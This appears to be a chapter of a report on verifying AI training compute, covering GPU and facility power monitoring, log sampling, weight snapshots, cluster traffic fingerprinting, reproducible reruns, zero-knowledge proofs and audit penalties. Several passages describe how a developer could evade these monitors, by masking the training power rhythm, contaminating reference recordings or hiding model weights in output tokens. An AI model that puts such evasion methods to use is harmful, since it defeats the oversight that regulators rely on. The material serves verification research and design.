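In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson uses a similar probe but builds the detector without examples of training. The verifier records the work that the operator has declared and trains a program to recognize it and flag anything different. This suits an audit of cluster logs well, because the logs already record what each chip was supposed to be doing. If the "chat-serve" job in the earlier table of job records was really training, this method might catch it, whereas comparing GPU-hours with capacity would not.

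Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work consisted of idle time and the two stages of serving a language model (reading prompts and generating answers). When the program had complete reference recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

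The quality of the reference recordings proved critical. They are used to train the program to recognize declared work and to set the level at which it raises an alarm.

| Reference recordings | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 | One in 8.8 hours |
| Only generating answers | An alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 began | During 99.97% of idle time |
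| Generating answers to teach the program, with idle time added to set the alarm level | Missed all 188 | None |

If the reference included only one kind of work, the verifier would soon realize from the constant alarms that something was wrong. The mistake in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor is quiet and seems to be working well.

The same silent failure can occur if the reference recordings include training runs. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the program no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled declared work. In a separate test, including about 7% training in the recordings used to teach the program was enough to hide ordinary training of the same kind. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings closely enough to know that no training took place during them.

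Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on work that the verifier knows is training. In the last row's case, the program flagged only 0.17% of this work, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But after training had contaminated the alarm level, the program still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the harder case. The test work should therefore resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

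An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work almost always set off the alarm, and so did a training run that discarded every update and produced no new model. The experiment also used only one small model on one chip. A company serving many models would need recordings of every kind of work, made over several days. In a smaller test with recordings from a single session, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same work done on other days.

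### The rhythm of training in a facility's power

Installing a probe on every chip in a cluster the size of C would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead look for signs of training in a whole facility's power draw.

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step. They draw a lot of power while calculating how to change the model, then less while exchanging results, by about 30% in the published measurements behind the study. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls at a steady rhythm. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

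The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, which makes it hard to find with a test for one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies in every segment. The program then looks for the best path through the segments:

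**score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of segments**

A real training rhythm gives a high score because the path can follow it as its frequency drifts. Random fluctuations score lower because following them requires large jumps in frequency. The program reports training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run reach.

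The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With such a meter, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. At one reading a second, the method's detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity meter, which might store a reading every 15 minutes, would be too slow for this method but good enough for the energy check on C.

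Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But training runs last for days or months, so a verifier can combine many recordings. After a day, a test that did this had detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Monitoring for longer would not have detected all the rest, because the evidence did not build up in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

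In experiments with a small language model (30 million parameters), the two most effective methods of hiding training needed 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same quality as honest training. With a 93% increase, work that takes 9 million GPU-hours when done honestly would take 17.4 million. Cluster C had only 10 million idle GPU-hours, so the developer could not have fitted all of that work into them. But nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

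The biggest weakness is that the power traces are simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than the simulated version, the false-alarm rate would be higher. Some legitimate work, such as processing requests in large batches, may look like training. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also smooth out training's rhythm, and data centres may install it simply to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the storage.

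### Which measurement a reported total needs

Even a perfect training detector could not produce a total to compare with the reported one, because it only detects whether training occurred during a given period. The facility-meter method can show that a large run took place, but it can't distinguish 63 million GPU-hours from 72 million. Kimpson and colleagues note that finding the size of a run would require knowing the total energy it used.

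The verifier should therefore start with the amount of chip use. For cluster C, this means using the energy readings to find out whether the chips were busy for about 17 million or 26 million GPU-hours. If it was 26 million, the verifier should then check the type of work, because the developer may say that the extra hours went to serving customers. Signs of training during those hours would contradict that claim.

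The distinction between training and inference doesn't match the rules for which compute counts toward the total. The European Commission's rule would count rollouts generated during reinforcement learning, but a detector would probably classify them as inference. For a model trained mainly with reinforcement learning, a total based only on detected training could be far too low.

None of these methods can identify which model was being trained, either. If C was training throughout the disputed hours, the developer could still say it was training a different model. The verifier could then ask to see that model and its saved checkpoints. Detecting the type of work would be much more useful for checking a disclosure of how a company divides its compute, because the type of work is part of that claim.

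The methods also differ in what a verifier must arrange before the run.

| Measurement | What it can show | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier's meter | How much energy the site used, and so roughly how long its chips were busy | Usually nothing new |
| Fast facility meter | When a large training run was taking place | A meter that takes at least two readings a second |
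| Current probes | Whether a chip did undeclared work | A probe on each chip, and supervised reference recordings |
| Chip counters | Whether each chip was training | Protection against false readings |

A verifier who arrives after the run will often have only the electricity supplier's meter readings. The verifier can't calculate an accurate FLOP count from these, but the disagreement about C is over GPU-hours, and a gap of 9 million GPU-hours is large enough to show up on an ordinary electricity meter.

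## Sampling logged work and running it again

Power meters and chip counters can show that cluster C was busy during the disputed hours, but not which model it was training. To find that out, a verifier has to examine the work itself. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the developer used, so the verifier reruns small parts of a random sample.

### How many jobs to check

Suppose a log lists N jobs, d of them false, and the verifier checks n jobs at random. Each false job escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of missing them all that the verifier will accept, gives a formula that nuclear inspectors also use:

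**n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

For a log of 10,000 jobs and a 5% risk, the sample sizes are:

| False jobs in the log | Jobs to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A dishonest developer would therefore falsify as few records as possible. This is easy because compute jobs differ so much in size. One job on all 12,500 of C's chips for 30 days uses 9 million GPU-hours, the entire amount in dispute. If the developer logged that job under another project's name, a verifier who gave every job the same chance of being selected would have to check 9,500 jobs.

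It is much better to draw GPU-hours instead of jobs, so that a job's chance of selection is proportional to its size. The mislabelled job would hold 9 of the 72 million logged GPU-hours, or 12.5%. The number of draws needed is then:

**draws = ln β ÷ ln(1 − false share)**

For a share of 12.5% and a 5% risk, this comes to 23 draws, regardless of the size of the cluster or whether the 9 million hours are in one job or a thousand. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calculates that 300 checks without a failure show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the work was false. Showing that less than 0.1% was false takes 3,000 checks.

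The verifier must obtain a copy of the log before announcing the sample. Otherwise the developer could correct only the sampled records.

### Finding hours that are missing from the log

A deleted job leaves no log entry to sample, so the verifier has to sample from the hardware inventory, picking a random chip and a random hour. If 9 million of the three clusters' 76.7 million chip-hours went to hidden work, about 24 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those hidden chip-hours.

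Sampling from the 13.7 million hours with no job record would be faster, because hidden work would make up 66% of them and three draws would be enough. But the verifier would still have to sample the logged hours to find mislabelled jobs.

Sampling an hour of hidden work is not enough to detect it, because the log shows the chip as idle. The verifier also needs a record from that hour that identifies the chip, would have been different if the chip had been idle, and could not have been altered or deleted by the developer afterwards. To link the work to a particular model, the record must also depend on that model's weights (its parameters) or data.

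If only half of the chip-hours had such a record, and the gaps were random, the verifier would need about 50 draws instead of 24. If the developer could choose where the gaps fell, it would hide the work there, and no number of draws would find it. A verifier should therefore treat a missing record as a failed check unless the developer can document a fault.

### Snapshots of a model's weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips record evidence of the training they run. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip, copy those weights to the developer's storage and calculate their hash. A hash is a short code computed from data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The chip would keep the hash in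 memory that only the firmware can write to. Because the timing is random, the developer couldn't swap in fake weights just before a snapshot.

The developer would keep a training transcript of the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes of model weights stored on them. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them, and the verifier would rerun parts of that transcript.

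Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. Only 0.4% of chip-hours would contain a snapshot, so the verifier has to sample whole chips. If all of C's chips secretly trained for 30 days, about 95% of them would hold a snapshot from that period. C has 35% of the chips in the three clusters, so inspecting eight chips chosen at random from all three would find at least one of these snapshots with 96% probability.

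Shavit also calculated how many inspections a regulator would need each year to have a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, the regulator would need 771 inspections for runs of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for runs of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit could belong to a permitted run. The example model, at 72 million GPU-hours, is less than 3% above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so few of its snapshots would come from after it crossed. A snapshot from an hour that the developer logged as idle would still show that the log was false.

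A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed.

Shavit built no prototype and presents all this as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware would have to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit gives no measured overhead, but notes that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

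### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, record what enters and leaves the cluster without interfering with the chips. All traffic passes through a gateway. To remove places where the developer could hide messages, the gateway overwrites the freely chosen fields in each packet's header with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data.

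Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let each side see exactly what the other's equipment sends. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers, so neither controls them.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the developer must supply the original data and the inputs behind it, and a separate secure cluster runs the work again to see whether it produces the same traffic.

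The main running cost is storage. For 100,000 GPUs answering requests at full speed, the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The true figure could be far lower, because they assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. They have tested the idea only in a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

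This design is less useful for checking a training total than for checking inference. The gateway records results leaving the cluster, and training a model for 72 million GPU-hours produces a file no larger than training it for 63 million. According to Cankaya, monitoring training would require the boundary to enclose the whole training cluster, or the verifier would have to tap the cluster's internal networks, which carry far more data.

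However, the fingerprints could test one likely excuse. If the developer said C's extra 9 million GPU-hours went to serving customers, it should have enough stored answers with matching hashes to account for that time.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A second run may differ slightly from the first, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and a developer could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer with a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. This leak would close if the second run reproduced the first exactly.

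### Why a second run gives different results

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2. Two orders give results that still differ after rounding to 16 bits. A GPU divides each large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. If the same training is run on two types of GPU, the small differences grow over many steps until the two models have clearly different weights.

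An earlier method, called proof of learning, accepted a rerun if it ended close enough to the developer's checkpoint. Other researchers then showed how to forge transcripts that passed this test.

Srivastava and colleagues instead made the two runs match exactly. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally the two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. So the developer records which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice if its own chip would have rounded the other way.

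This method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded choices in each step, so a better way of predicting which ones it will need could make the log much smaller. However, large developers train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and switching to longer ones would slow their chips considerably.

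Exact matching also makes disputes easier to settle. Both sides hash their checkpoints into a tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons.

More recent work avoids much of the performance loss by controlling the order of the sums. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that inference gives exactly the same results when run again on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces this to the software and the shape of the input, which together fix the order of the sums. The exceptions are programs in which threads add to a shared total as they finish, so the order varies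 from run to run.

A developer that avoids such programs has to log the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the batch size. Cankaya argues that a verifier with these details can reproduce the original rounding even on different hardware, and has demonstrated this with a software emulator for a model with 4 billion parameters. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes the problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. The results are identical on different machines, but the developer would have to run its models in this format.

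In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much training slows when it has to be exactly repeatable. Using eight H100s and a version of Llama with 7 billion parameters, they found that training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Developers often divide each layer of a larger model among the chips in a server, which must then exchange their results. The settings that made this exchange repeatable cut its bandwidth by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a faster program, but it does not exist yet.

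Some verifiers may still prefer to accept a close match. In tests on fine-tuning, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the numerical error stayed small but grew with segment length. Shorter segments therefore allow a tighter tolerance, but the developer has to save more checkpoints.

### Running parts of the example again

The example run used 72 million GPU-hours over 90 days, or about 33,000 each hour. Repeating 24 of those hours would take 800,000 GPU-hours, or 1.1% of the run.

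Storing the checkpoints would be cheap. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so hourly checkpoints would total roughly 1.7 petabytes and cost about €31,000 at the drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues use. An exact restart also needs the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and storing those could multiply the cost several times.

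Each rerun also gives the verifier the independent operation count that a reliable utilisation figure needs.

Reruns are less reliable for finding missing work. Suppose the developer cut 9 million GPU-hours of consecutive training, about 270 hourly segments, from its transcript. Only one of the remaining 1,890 segments would be false, the one in which the weights jump from their values before the cut to their values after it. The verifier would have to rerun about 1,800 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it, by the formula for a single false record.

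The verifier can avoid this by looking at how far the weights moved in every segment, which requires no reruns. Shavit suggests that developers disclose these distances to help the verifier choose which segments to rerun. A jump that covers 270 hours of training would probably stand out.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two further checks for a developer that commits to its training data in advance and publishes hashes at every step. Taps on the network between servers would count the steps, exposing any that the developer left out. If the developer instead trained on extra data, some steps would use text missing from the committed set. The chance of detecting this is:

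**1 − (declared data ÷ actual data)^challenges**

If the developer had declared 63 units of data and used 72, the verifier would need 23 challenges for a 95% chance of detection.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could replace

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets a verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. With such proofs, the developer could repeat the sampled work on its own chips, and the verifier would not need a trusted machine or access to the model.

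In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes hashes of its training data, starting weights and model design before training begins. During training, its chips hash the intermediate results of every layer. The verifier later picks a training step and some random entries in its intermediate results. The developer repeats the step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the data it committed to. If 1% of a result's entries had been changed, checking 4,605 of its entries would almost certainly reveal the change.

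| Item, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 1.6% to 8.2% of training | Measured on a much smaller model |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% of training | Estimated |
| Proof of one complete training step | $14,000, or seven hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| About 10,600 challenges of various sizes | $326,000 | Estimated |
| Checks aimed only at the compute total | $15,000 to $25,000 | Estimated |

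The 10,600 challenges would cost an estimated 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times the original computation. The new design avoids most of this overhead by proving only sampled entries and doing the training calculations outside the proof.

Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the most important part, the backward pass of a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the method if this failed. The method also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, so it would leave out many of today's leading models. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

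Proofs for inference are further along. Cankaya cites a system that proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-GPU fleet's requests were false. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the exact output of the original chips.

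### Who runs the segment and what the verifier learns

A transcript contains the model's weights, training data and methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The designs differ in who can see them.

| Design | Where the rerun takes place | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The auditor's own GPUs | Everything needed to repeat the training |
| Shavit | A neutral cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage | Whether the segment passed |
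| Cankaya | Separate systems inside the developer's data centre | An agreed verdict and, after a failure, the hashes of the suspicious data |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The developer's own chips | A proof, the number of layers and the model's approximate size |

In Shavit's design, the verifier gives a neutral cluster the hashes from the transcript, and the developer gives it the data. The cluster checks that the data matches the hashes, reruns the segment and reports only whether the segment passed. Both sides have to trust the cluster, which could be difficult for rival governments.

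Cankaya therefore proposes at least three systems from separate suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, controlled by a much simpler device that it trusts. The simple device compares the chip's output with the developer's claimed result, which it withholds from the chip so that a compromised chip can't return the expected answer.

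Even hashes can reveal short answers to customers, because a verifier could hash every likely answer and look for matches in the records. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

These precautions are meant mainly for states that distrust each other. A domestic regulator could instead appoint an auditor bound by confidentiality and have it repeat segments on machines rented from an unrelated cloud company. Using the developer's own cluster would be cheaper, but the developer already has the checkpoint that the rerun should produce and could return a copy of it without rerunning the segment.

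## Writing the finding and following up a discrepancy

After adding up the logs, checking the chips' capacity and reading the electricity meters, the verifier should write a finding that states the total compute the evidence supports and whether the model crossed the threshold. The verifier should leave out the developer's motives unless there is separate evidence of them, because an honest mistake and a deliberate omission can produce identical figures.

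### Four possible findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The records agree | Matching totals, outside support for the idle time, and a measured utilisation |
| The records agree after a documented correction | A document from before the audit that explains the whole error, and support from a record that the developer does not control |
| The range crosses the threshold | At least one correction on each side of the threshold that fits all the evidence |
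| Independent evidence contradicts the report | A record of the same work that the developer could not have altered, and a gap larger than that record's own error |

The three clusters could lead to any of these findings, depending on what else the verifier learns. If C's accounts had shown 17 million GPU-hours from the start, the finding might read:

> The reported total of 63 million GPU-hours matches the records of clusters A, B and C, and the electricity supplier's readings support the idle time at C. At the measured utilisation of 38% to 42%, the model took between 8.5 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP on these clusters, below the threshold of 10^26.

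Without the electricity readings, the verifier could write only that the developer's records agree with each other.

If C's accounts show 26 million because someone mistyped 17 million, the verifier needs to see the original entry:

> A typing error in cluster C's accounts overstated its use by 9 million GPU-hours, as C's monthly statements and electricity readings show. With that entry corrected, the records support the reported total of 63 million GPU-hours.

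If C's job log is lost and nothing replaces it, the range answer goes into the finding unchanged:

> The evidence is consistent with a total of 63 to 72 million GPU-hours, or 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence does not establish whether it exceeded 10^26.

Finally, suppose an unrelated cloud company ran C and kept its own record of the model's jobs:

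> The cloud company's records show 26 million GPU-hours for this model on cluster C, 9 million more than the developer counted. The reported total of 63 million GPU-hours should therefore be about 72 million.

This last finding doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold because 72 million GPU-hours would cross it only if utilisation was above 39%, and the measured range starts at 38%. The verifier can therefore prove that the report is wrong, but not that the model crossed the threshold.

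### From a question to a rerun

The verifier should secure copies of the logs and backups before asking about them, since the developer will learn from the first question which records are in doubt. It then makes sense to start with the steps that take the least work, which also expose the fewest secrets.

| Step | What to ask for at cluster C | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the developer calculated 63 million, and where C's 26 million came from | Whether someone mistyped a figure or counted different work |
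| Missing records | A backup of the job log, repair tickets, delivery notes | Whether jobs are missing, and why chips were idle |
| Outside companies' data | The electricity supplier's readings; the cloud company's logs if C is rented | Roughly how long the chips were busy |
| Site measurement | A count of the chips, and power readings from C's racks | How much work C could have done, and how much power its chips draw when busy |
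| Rerun | Checkpoints and training data from the disputed days | Whether C was training this model |

The verifier can stop when every explanation that still fits the evidence leads to the same finding. For the 10^26 threshold, at 40% utilisation, it only needs to know whether C supplied more than 24.2 million GPU-hours.

It should also stop if the next step would cost more than it is worth. A step is worth taking if:

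**chance that it changes the finding × cost of a wrong finding > cost of the step**

Rerunning 24 hours of the example run would take 800,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.2 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. If the rerun had a 5% chance of changing the finding, it would be worthwhile only if a wrong finding would cost more than $24 million.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between states, sets a stricter standard. The two sides would agree beforehand on how to escalate an investigation, and the procedure would always end by attributing the problem to technical error or malice. They would also test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The proposal cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous signs.

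A compute audit often can't determine whether a discrepancy was an error or deliberate, because the necessary records may no longer exist. The verifier should then publish the range of possible compute use and list the missing evidence. A law could also require the developer to treat the model as above the threshold until it supplies that evidence. This would be hard on an honest developer that had lost a log, but it would remove the benefit of losing logs on purpose without the verifier having to accuse anyone.

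### What each kind of mistake costs

A false accusation can drive away a developer's customers, lower its share price and leave it with legal fees, and it makes other developers less willing to cooperate. A missed violation leaves a model outside the rules meant for it and encourages other developers to under-report. With a given measurement, the verifier can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

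The earlier example, in which the shortfall is 1.28 times the standard error of the verifier's estimate, shows how these costs determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose again that five reports in 100 have this shortfall and the rest are honest. The alarm line with the lowest expected cost, in standard errors, is:

**alarm line = 1.28 ÷ 2 + ln(K) ÷ 1.28**

K is the number of honest reports per false one (19), multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a missed violation.

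| Cost of a missed violation, compared with a false alarm | Alarm line | False-alarm rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.94 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5 times as much | 1.68 | 5% | 34% |
| 10 times as much | 1.14 | 13% | 56% |
| 50 times as much | −0.12 | 55% | 92% |

The usual false-alarm rate of 5% therefore suits a verifier who considers a missed violation about five times as bad as a false alarm. If false reports were rarer, the same verifier would want a rate below 5%.

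The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the verifier does next. A polite question does little harm, so the verifier can ask one on weak evidence and make accusations only when a report fails a further check. In this example, a 5% false-alarm rate flags about two false reports and five honest ones in every 100. Suppose the verifier then compares all seven with outside records, and this second check catches 95% of false reports and clears 99% of honest ones. About 97% of the reports that fail both checks would be false. That figure holds only if the two checks have unrelated errors, so the second can't rely on the same utilisation figure as the first.

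Statistics can't determine how bad a missed violation is. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article argues that AI verification faces the same difficulty, because any extra assurance may expose valuable secrets.

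### What a disclosure should contain

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish the remaining doubt along with the figures. Each of their proposed disclosures, perhaps one every two weeks, would contain:

- the estimated split of the company's compute
- the methods used to make and audit the estimate
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
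- the ratios for converting between chip types
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance AI capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

The project descriptions help readers check the labels. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

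Dean and Larsen think that the basic method of logging and classifying jobs would not be enough during a real slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They estimated this figure by reasoning about possible attacks and countermeasures, not by running a trial audit. They published the proposal quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

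Even if the estimate is right, its usefulness depends on the question it is used to answer. Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is over the cap but still far below the 66% in their example of a company without one.

An error of that size would be much too large for checking a single model. Over 90 days, 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic is 154 million GPU-hours, which is enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

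### Penalties and the chance of an audit

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for other breaches by these providers.

California's SB 53 has a much lower maximum penalty, $1 million per violation. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute total might fall outside both bans. Dean and Larsen would therefore start by making the disclosure part of the company's SB 53 framework, which would strengthen the case that a false figure breaks the law.

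Game theorists have studied how penalties and audits work together since the 1960s, originally for arms-control treaties. In an inspection game, an operator decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to check. In a simple version, cheating stops paying when:

**audit probability × chance of detection × fine > gain from cheating**

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by reporting a total below the threshold. The table shows how often the regulator would have to audit to remove that gain.

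| Fine | Audits needed if each detects 36% of false reports | Audits needed if each detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| $60 million | 93% of reports | 37% of reports |
| $600 million | 9% of reports | 4% of reports |

With a $1 million fine, the developer would still gain from a false report even if the regulator audited every report and caught every false one. With larger fines, a better test can cut the number of audits needed by more than half. If the regulator can prove only half of the violations it detects, it needs twice as many audits.

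In the standard game, a regulator that chooses its audits case by case responds to a higher fine by auditing less, and developers cheat as often as before. The regulator can avoid this by announcing an audit rate slightly above the one at which developers would break even by cheating, and keeping to it even after years of honest reports.

Dean and Larsen would eventually put the disclosure in a company's financial reports, or require it through a regulation with serious penalties. Executives of US public companies personally certify these reports, and investors can sue over false statements that matter to them. Dean and Larsen expect this liability to prompt companies to check their own figures, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. They acknowledge that it would not stop executives willing to deceive, or a conspiracy hidden from the leadership.

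This argument is stronger for a company's overall split than for one model's total. Investors have good reason to care whether a company uses most of its compute for research or for paying customers. A large company's financial auditors might consider the $13.5 million cost of the disputed hours at C immaterial. The figure would matter to investors mainly if crossing the threshold brought costly duties.

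Financial auditing offers a way to report on evidence that the public can't see. Auditors of US public companies describe "critical audit matters", the judgements they found especially difficult. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, praises the accounting firm EY for describing how it assessed whether a Louisiana data-centre venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet, which depended on contracts that investors couldn't read. A compute auditor could similarly explain how it judged the utilisation figure without publishing the logs. But EY left out details of the venture's structure that Usvyatsky thinks investors needed, so this kind of report can still leave readers relying on the auditor's word.

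Even without an audit, whistleblowers raise the chance that a falsified log is detected. If ten people know about the falsification and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, with harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it describes auditors with extensive access as preferable.

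SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover an engineer who maintains the job logs. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if they reported a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

### Who does the auditing

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor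 model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Accord offers little help with compute totals. The commitments quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* cover models' capabilities and alignment, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not compute records. A company could still ask its new auditor to check those records. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

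Outside evaluators were already arguing with the companies over similar questions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, calls for evaluators to control what they publish and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also rules out evaluators being owned by AI companies or having other significant business with them.

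In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members depend on charities and donors with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between the two. He adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's detailed standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

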